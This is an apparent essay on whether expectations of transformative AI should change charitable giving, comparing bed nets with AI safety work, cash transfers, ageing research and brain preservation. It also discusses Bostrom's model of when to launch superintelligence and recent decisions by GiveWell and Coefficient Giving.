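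The baseline result fails a simple check. An American with an average share of GDP, about $85,000 a year, would give up roughly $134,000 over the decade to cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth only $33,000. The model appears to include ten years of spending when calculating the fall in risk, but only one year of lost income when calculating the cost. With the full cost included, even the first dollar spent would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the baseline would justify no spending. With a 5% risk, the first dollar would buy about $2 worth. The argument for large public spending may well still hold, but it requires a higher risk or more effective spending than the baseline assumes.

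Even a corrected model would apply to a government's spending decisions rather than a donor's. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) pointed out that nets save lives about 2,000 times more cheaply than the $10 million per life Jones uses. By Jones's figure, a government should be willing to spend $1 million to save an American life, but a donor could save about 200 people by spending the same money on nets.

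That is roughly what the model's baseline implies for the first $1 billion. A year of American GDP is about $29 trillion, so $1 billion would cut the risk by 0.000012 percentage points. That would save about 1,000 lives worldwide in expectation, compared with 200,000 for nets. But Jones assumed the effectiveness figure, and it describes spending on the scale of whole economies, so the first billion could easily do far more good than an average billion out of several trillion.

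*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026), written several years before it was published, tries to estimate the price more directly. It warns against confusing what something is worth with what it costs. NunoSempere would pay $6,000 for good headphones if there were no alternative, but can buy excellent ones for under $500. Likewise, a donor who would pay billions to reduce the risk slightly should still look for the cheapest way to do it.

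NunoSempere guesses that the whole field of AI safety has reduced existential risk by 0.01 to 2 percentage points. He also guesses that the field contains 300 to 10,000 people, who each cost $70,000 to $150,000 a year and have worked for three to seven years. Together, these ranges imply that each reduction of 0.01 percentage points cost $1.8 million to $1.25 billion. Saving the same number of people with nets would cost $4.1 billion, so safety work would be between 3 and 2,300 times as cost-effective. On Jones's baseline, the same reduction would cost about $840 billion, and nets would be 200 times as cost-effective. The choice therefore depends on how much safety work reduces the risk, which neither calculation measures.

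In the same way, Hazem estimates that a new graduate who works on AI safety for about 3.6 years before AGI arrives does as much good as $13.6 million given to GiveWell's charities. Hazem assumes that each doubling of total safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe by 5% of its current level, and that there is a 30% chance that nobody equally good would have taken the job.

The estimate needs two large adjustments, in opposite directions. It counts 90 billion people, about 82 billion of whom aren't born yet. Counting only living people lowers the career's value to about $1.2 million. But the estimate also mistakenly uses a catastrophe risk of 0.75% instead of Samotsvety's 25%, and correcting that would raise the value to about $41 million. If a donor paid the researcher's salary at NunoSempere's rates, each dollar would do roughly 75 to 160 times as much good as a dollar spent on nets.

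That result depends heavily on the 5% figure, which Hazem admits nobody has measured. A commenter on another post had suggested 5–10% per doubling, and Hazem used the lower end. If the true figure were 0.05%, the corrected estimate would put safety work and nets about level. I don't know of any evidence that clearly rules that out.

### Safety work that does nothing or makes things worse

The strongest reason to prefer nets is that safety work could also raise the risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to Hazem that the hard part is having a positive effect at all, since overstating the success of research can encourage false hope. Another commenter, Michael Dickens, argued that much past safety research made AI easier to sell, which sped up its development. NunoSempere added that the movement worried about AI helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose success then attracted less scrupulous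 competitors.

The research group Rethink Priorities has modeled a small AI safety project that could have no effect or do harm. By default, the project has a 96.4% chance of making no difference. If it does make a difference, the effect has a 70% chance of being good and a 30% chance of being bad. If the good and bad effects are equally large, the project's expected benefit is 1.44% of what it would achieve if it were certain to work (3.6% × 0.4). Lowering the chance of a good effect from 70% to 55% would cut that expected benefit by three-quarters. The large chance of having no effect is less of a problem because a donor can fund many projects, but funding more of them doesn't help if they are harmful on average.

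Bed nets don't have this problem, because researchers have tested them in randomised trials that compared deaths in villages with and without nets. No one can run such a trial for extinction, because there is only one world to test. At the high-cost end of NunoSempere's range, safety work is about three times as cost-effective as nets if it works as intended. A donor who sees a 35% chance that it instead does as much harm as it was meant to do good should be roughly indifferent between the two.

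But the trials show only that more children survive childhood. They provide no evidence on whether medicine will stop ageing, or whether a child in Zambia will receive the treatment. A donor who prefers nets because the evidence is better can't then use 1,400 speculative years to explain why nets are so valuable. The evidence supports the ordinary case for nets, which is already strong. A donor who does count the speculative years should also consider speculative ways of protecting them.

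### Bostrom's case for not waiting too long

Another way to get more living people to the new medicine would be to develop superintelligence sooner. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers when that would be worth the risk, and compares it to surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Bostrom's simplest calculation resembles the break-even risk for the child. The average living person has 40 years left, or 1,400 if superintelligence goes well, so launching it immediately raises life expectancy if

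(1 − c) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%. If medicine added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would be 33%.

This calculation compares launching now with never launching. In practice people could wait while researchers make the technology safer, but others would die in the meantime. If the risk of catastrophe falls at a steady rate k, the model's best time to launch is when it has dropped to

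(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + k)

where m₀ is the yearly risk of death before superintelligence and m₁ the yearly risk afterwards. Beyond that point, another year of safety research would save fewer people than would die during the year. These are some of the resulting waits, counting all years equally:

| Yearly fall in catastrophe risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
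| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 31 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |

(The paper prints 14.3 years where the table has 31. A reader spotted the mistake, and the formula confirms the correction.) Waiting is best when the risk is high and safety research is making real but slow progress. If research makes no progress, people die during the wait without any reduction in risk. If it moves very quickly, a short wait is enough. Discounting later years at 3% favours waiting longer, and with a 50% risk and no safety progress, it favours never launching.

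Bostrom favors moving quickly until AGI is possible and then pausing briefly before using it widely. Researchers could learn much more from the finished system than from its predecessors, so a pause at that stage should improve safety the most. In most versions of his model, the pause lasts between a few months and a few years.

The model overstates the harm of delay, though. It gives everyone a 2.5% chance of dying each year, which would mean about 205 million deaths a year. The paper's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year. Most people alive today are too young to face a 2.5% annual risk soon, even if they have 40 years left on average. If AI risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, using realistic death rates raises the optimal wait from eight months to roughly ten years. The 97% limit doesn't change, but the case for hurrying becomes much weaker.

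A small concern for future generations has a similar effect. One commenter recalculated the same example for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy to make humanity more likely to survive. These people would wait 11 years and still expect to live about 1,000 more. Bostrom accepts that people care about more than their own years of life, and says the paper doesn't by itself support any policy.

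The model also assumes that everyone benefits. If only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires received the medicine, average life expectancy would rise by a little over four hours, and almost no risk would be worth it for the average person. Whatever the average benefit, Haggstrom would require informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launched superintelligence. I find this objection hard to answer, because a bed net recipient in Zambia has no say in what an AI company in California builds.

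But Bostrom reasonably warns about badly designed pauses. Governments might exempt military projects, or companies might move to countries with weaker rules. Computer hardware could also improve so much during a pause on building new models that progress is dangerously sudden once the pause ends. We can't learn from a model of the ideal delay whether a real attempt to slow AI would come close to it.

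### Why saving lives doesn't require faster AI

Buying bed nets doesn't change when superintelligence arrives. A donor can believe that an early death deprives someone of centuries of life and still want AI companies to slow down.

Children saved by nets have more reason than most people to want a delay. At the Nigerian death rates used earlier, a child who is now five has roughly a 0.5% chance of dying in each year of their teens. If the catastrophe risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait for this child is about 15 years under Bostrom's formula. A sixty-year-old in the same country, who has nearly a 3% chance of dying each year, should want no wait. Bostrom notes this conflict between young and old, and argues that giving extra weight to people who are badly off would favour an earlier launch, since the old, the sick and the very poor have less to lose.

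The argument for hurrying to build transformative AI is that people die while they wait for it, so each malaria death that nets prevent slightly weakens that argument. Bostrom wrote in reply to a commenter that if people could become safe, both individually and as a civilisation, even existing people's interests would favour a much slower pace. A donor could therefore fund both malaria prevention and groups that campaign for a pause without contradicting themselves.

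### Research on ageing

Around 100,000 people a day die of causes linked to ageing. If everyone had access to a cure, bringing it forward by two days would save 200,000 people, the same number that $1 billion spent on bed nets would save. By this comparison, research on ageing seems very cost-effective.

Transformative AI would make funding research now a less effective way to bring a cure forward. Suppose it speeds up biology tenfold, as Amodei predicts. Work that would take scientists 20 days now would then take two, so a donor has to pay for 20 days of today's progress to bring the cure forward by two. If the field spent $5 billion a year, 20 days of its work would cost about $270 million. Spending $1 billion on research would then match spending it on nets if the extra money were at least 27% as productive as the average dollar. That seems possible, but most of the steps to a cure may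 not yet be known, and more money doesn't always help scientists find them faster.

The cure also has to make old people young again. Most of those who die while waiting for it are old, and a treatment that only stopped ageing would do little for them. Bringing such a treatment forward by two days would be worth far less than saving 200,000 children.

The most useful research to fund now is probably the kind that AI can't speed up. For example, scientists could collect blood samples from thousands of people and follow them for ten years, so that a tested biomarker already exists when an AI proposes its first drug for ageing.

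The evidence for treatments that slow aging comes mostly from animals and is so far much weaker than the evidence for bed nets. But a successful treatment could eventually help almost anyone, including people in rich countries whom bed nets won't save. It could also reduce the pressure to build superintelligence quickly. Bostrom suggests that if we became confident that we could slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for safer AI.

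### Preserving the brain after death

Brain preservation tries to help people who die too soon to reach that future. In cryonics, a team cools the body or head to a very low temperature soon after death. Another method fixes the brain's structure in place with chemicals such as formaldehyde. Supporters hope that much more advanced medicine could one day repair the brain, or that a computer could run a copy of the mind. A person-affecting donor would need to decide whether that copy would be the same person.

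Bostrom thinks there is "at least a somewhat decent chance" that existing methods already preserve enough of the brain, and have for decades. Nobody has revived a preserved human brain, so his estimate is a judgement about what future technology could recover. Hardly anyone uses these methods, which he attributes to social obstacles and the prospect of waking up cut off from the life one knew.

Cryonics is a poor use of charitable money even on generous assumptions. Providers generally charge tens of thousands of dollars or more. At $30,000, preserving someone would cost six times as much as saving a life with bed nets, even if revival were certain. With a 5% chance of revival, it would cost $600,000 per person revived, and the price of preservation would have to fall to $250 to match nets. The preserved person would also gain no years of life before transformative AI arrives, while a child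 saved by a net would gain ten. A catastrophe that killed everyone else would probably destroy the stored brains too.

Brain preservation is also of little use to the child in Zambia. It works best when a trained team is waiting at the bedside, and somebody then has to look after the brain for decades. A family several hours from a clinic has no such team and nobody to store the brain. Those best placed to use it are old or terminally ill people in rich countries who can plan ahead and pay for it themselves.

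Cheap, reliable brain preservation would matter more for when to launch AI. One commenter on Bostrom's paper argued that if a superintelligence could recover most people from preserved brains, it would be absurd to launch one immediately at a 50% risk of catastrophe. People who died during a delay could still reach the future if preserved, but a failed launch would leave nobody to revive them.

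## What funders have done and how to check a decision

In July 2026 the grantmaker Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 allocation to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. Its published reasons for the increase don't include the possibility that people saved now will live for centuries, though someone could easily assume they do because it is also rapidly expanding its work on transformative AI.

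### Why Coefficient Giving is spending faster

*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) explains that Coefficient Giving raised the allocation mainly because it expects much more money for global health in the coming years, from its largest funder, Good Ventures, and from other donors. Lives are cheaper to save now than they will be once more donors are looking for the same opportunities. Charities also need time to hire staff and expand into new regions before they can use larger sums.

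That money may never come. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), the amount depends on the value of extremely volatile assets, how much of that value goes to charity soon, and how much of the giving supports global health. Coefficient Giving doesn't name the assets. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* discusses an estimate of $40 billion a year in new giving, about five times what the Gates Foundation gives. That estimate rests largely on the valuations of two companies. The prospect of donations from AI wealth may therefore have influenced this decision more than the prospect of medicine developed with AI.

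Coefficient Giving lists AI progress as a secondary reason to spend sooner. If transformative AI goes well, it could make the world so rich that poor people need much less aid, and any money a funder had saved would then do little good. Suppose a funder plans to spend $1 billion evenly over 20 years and sees a 50% chance that AI will end the need for aid after ten years. If that happens, $500 million would be left unspent, so the expected waste is $250 million.

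This is a reason to spend sooner, and it applies to cash transfers as much as to nets, even if nobody lives past 70. Someone who rejects the argument about long lives could therefore still agree with Coefficient Giving's decision. The prospect of centuries of extra life favours nets over cash, but it gives a donor hardly any reason to hurry, as long as the money is spent well before transformative AI arrives. In the base case, saving a five-year-old today adds 1,410 years if all goes well, and saving a different five-year-old in five years' time would add 1,405.

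Spending faster also means accepting less cost-effective grants. Coefficient Giving used to require a health grant to save a year of healthy life for about $50, and now accepts $100. It calls the increase a one-off surge.

### Preparing for arrival

Coefficient Giving is spending far less on studying what transformative AI would mean for global health than on GiveWell's recommendations. *Coefficient Giving RFP* (Mousa, 2026) announced a call for proposals in June and noted that global health funders have historically assumed a future much like the past. The call offers $10–30 million, or 1–3% of the year's allocation to GiveWell's recommendations.

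Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* leaves extinction-level outcomes to a separate fund and excludes projects that only use AI as a tool in health or education. One example it gives is a grant of under $100,000 for research on how cost-effectiveness estimates should change, perhaps by weighting health differently relative to income. Other examples are helping poorer countries build clinical trial and regulatory systems before AI-enabled treatments overwhelm them, and designing an international institution to bring AI's benefits to the global poor.

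Bed nets add survivors, while several of these projects would raise a, the chance in the formula for one life that a survivor gets the new medicine. Raising a could matter enormously if the medicine adds centuries of life. Spending $20 million on nets would save about 3,600 children. If half of all survivors would get the medicine anyway, raising that chance by one in 500,000 for a billion poor people would add about as many years of life as the nets. But nobody could measure a change that small, and a report on drug regulation may well have no effect.

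Two months after the call, Conrad (2026) argued in *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are* that funders outside AI were still preparing mainly for a surge in donations and had done little about how AI could change the problems they work on. Conrad, who makes grants for alternatives to meat, sees at least a 50% chance of transformative AI within one to six years. He compares the situation to 2024, when global health funders knew that Donald Trump had about an even chance of winning the US election but mostly had no plan for the aid cuts that followed.

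The post recommends grants that would still make sense if AI came soon, especially ones that address whatever would hold a field back once research became fast. In global health, that obstacle might be getting a new drug to villages. Conrad was only about 70% confident in some version of the claim and based it on a rough impression of what other grantmakers were doing. Coefficient Giving's call is a small, partial counterexample.

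A commenter, Dicentra, found it strange to accept such short timelines without asking whether to work on AI instead. Conrad agreed, but thought most grantmakers would be more useful in the fields they know, and admitted this might be "a form of being in denial".

### What GiveWell has said

GiveWell doesn't appear to have published any account of how AI forecasts enter its estimates. Its *How We’re Searching for the Best Ways to Help in 2026* (2026) mentions AI as a tool for reviewing literature and checking models, and as something health programmes might use. *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), also from GiveWell, attributes the year's growth to a larger and more experienced team, bigger grants, cuts in foreign aid and a lower bar for cost-effectiveness. The nearest thing to an AI forecast in GiveWell's models is an allowance for upheaval, which it includes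 in its discount rate but doesn't apply to saved lives.

Leaving AI out of GiveWell's figures is defensible. Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive differ by decades, and accounting for it could raise or lower the value of a saved life, depending on ethical views that vary among donors. But donors who expect transformative AI then have to adjust the figures themselves.

GiveWell is also planning for years when, on short forecasts, transformative AI will already have arrived. *Help Us Respond to Enormous Global Needs* (2026) sets out GiveWell's aim to grant at least $2.5 billion in new malaria funding from 2027 through 2032. GiveWell's biggest grant so far gives AMF $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo from 2027 through 2029 (*Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date*). GiveWell expects this to avert roughly 67,000 deaths, or one for every $4,100. On the short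 forecast used earlier, there is a 60% chance that AI begins to change health somewhere before the last of those nets wear out. Without the nets, most of those deaths would happen before any new medicine could reach a Congolese village, so the grant looks sensible even on that forecast.

Some people who work for charities see little use for the forecasts. Someone working for AMF wrote in *Are AGI timelines ignored in EA work on other cause areas* that timelines don't matter in their daily work, because AGI doesn't yet make net distributions more efficient. In *Curious if GWWC takes into account existential risk*, a staff member of Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, was unsure what transformative AI should mean for the organisation. Both views are reasonable for people in those jobs, but a donor still has to choose which programme to fund.

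### Donors who reason in opposite directions

Donors with similar forecasts have reached very different conclusions. In *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, ScienceMon (2025) explains why a biologist with no skills in AI safety might give more to global health now. ScienceMon reasons that they won't be alive to help anyone in 2040 if superintelligence goes horribly, and that nobody will need the help very much if it goes wonderfully. Like Coefficient Giving's secondary reason, this argument is about when to give, not which programme to choose.

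Caleb Maresca replied that saving money to give later might be better. If AI replaces most human labour, billions of people could be out of work while investments grow quickly, and a donor who had saved could help more of them. This works only if the donor and the recipients survive and money is still useful. With a 30% risk of catastrophe, and a 50% chance that money still helps people if there is no catastrophe, savings would have to grow by about 11% a year for ten years to help as many people as the money could today (assuming the cost of helping each person stays the same). Tristan Cook guessed that money probably won't be useful by then and favoured giving faster.

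Jackson Wagner had once written that a funder who responded to imminent AGI by "dumping all their money into fast-acting welfare enhancements" was almost a parody. In the 2025 discussion, he was less critical of individual donors and looked for options between bed nets and AI safety research. One was lobbying to get AI-driven medical advances to poor countries quickly, which resembles some of the work Coefficient Giving later offered to fund.

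Others would drop global health altogether. Albert (2025), in *AI can solve all EA problems, so why keep focusing on them?*, wanted more money to go to AI safety because an aligned superintelligence could solve the other problems. One commenter answered that even if AGI were certain to eradicate all disease in five years, many children would die of malaria before then. Another doubted that their next dollar would affect AI at all. The first reply shows that bed nets still do good, but only the second gives a reason to fund them instead of AI safety.

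### A way to check the decision

A donor can test their own reasoning in four steps.

1. Write down T, c, a and L, and choose a valuation of long lives. Do this before calculating anything, because it's tempting to adjust a guess about access after seeing which charity it favours.
2. Rank the options as if transformative AI will never arrive.
3. Add transformative AI, then change one input at a time until the ranking reverses. Include the ordinary inputs, such as the cost of saving a life.
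4. Ask whether the choice would still be good if arrival took 50 years.

The second step shows whether expectations about AI change the decision. In Nardo's comparison of nets and cash, for example, nets would have come out ahead even without considering AI, given a realistic account of what cash does. The third step identifies what the donor should find out next. The fourth catches choices that can be justified only by a forecast that transformative AI will arrive soon, such as moving money from children to sixty-year-olds.

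The third step is to consider how uncertain the ordinary estimates are. GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) compares what GiveWell expected from past grants with what it now believes they achieved. GiveWell expected its first $17 million grant to New Incentives to avert about 4,000 deaths. It now estimates around 8,000, mainly because the programme cost half as much per child as predicted. In a programme that supplied chlorine for drinking water, about a third as many people used the chlorine as GiveWell had expected. If one option is estimated to be less than twice as good as another, an error of this size could reverse their ranking even before the effects of AI are considered.

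### Three donors choosing between nets and cash

Suppose three donors agree that, without transformative AI, nets are 2.5 times as good as cash, and that cash is worth the same in every outcome, but they disagree about most other things.

| | Optimist | Pessimist | Sceptic of short timelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (T) | 10 years | 10 years | 50 years |
| Catastrophe risk (c) | 10% | 60% | 5% |
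| Access (a) | 80% | 10% | 50% |
| Years after arrival with life extension (L) | 1,400 | 100 | 100 |
| Valuation | Every year counts equally | Diminishing returns | 3% annual discount |
| Nets compared with cash, no transformative AI | 2.5 times as good | 2.5 times as good | 2.5 times as good |
| Nets compared with cash, on the donor's forecast | 43 times | 1.5 times | 2.7 times |
| Nets compared with cash, if arrival takes 50 years | 44 times | 2.4 times | 2.7 times |

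For the optimist, a saved child gains 10 + 0.9 × [0.8 × 1,400 + 0.2 × 50] = 1,027 years. That is about 17 times the ordinary 60 years, and multiplying by 2.5 gives 43. The other two columns are calculated the same way, except that the donor's valuation is applied to each possible lifespan before averaging.

All three should choose nets over cash, even if transformative AI took 50 years to arrive. The optimist's estimate favours nets so heavily because of the new medicine, but nets would still be 2.3 times as good as cash if the medicine never reached the child. The optimist would prefer cash only if the risk of catastrophe reached about 99%. The sceptic would prefer nets at any level of risk, because a child who dies 50 years from now will already have had most of an ordinary life.

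The pessimist's choice of nets is less secure. Cash would be the better choice if the catastrophe risk were above 83%, if nets saved a third fewer lives per dollar than GiveWell estimates, or if the pessimist gave income 50% more weight than GiveWell does. An hour studying the evidence for nets would probably help this donor more than another hour on AI forecasts. Some of that evidence is reassuring. GiveWell compared children in the Democratic Republic of the Congo born just before and just after net campaigns, and found a fall in child deaths close to the 25% it had expected.

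The pessimist should give to AMF directly rather than to the All Grants Fund, which GiveWell now recommends. The fund can pay for any grant above GiveWell's bar, including pilots and research that may take years to produce benefits. Earlier this year, GiveWell lowered that bar from eight times its benchmark to six. It rates cash at three to four times the benchmark, so without transformative AI, a grant that only just clears the bar would be about 1.7 times as good as cash. Most of GiveWell's grants are well above the bar, but on the pessimist's forecast, one that only just clears it would do only as much good as cash. The optimist and the sceptic could give to either AMF or the fund and still expect to do more good than with cash.
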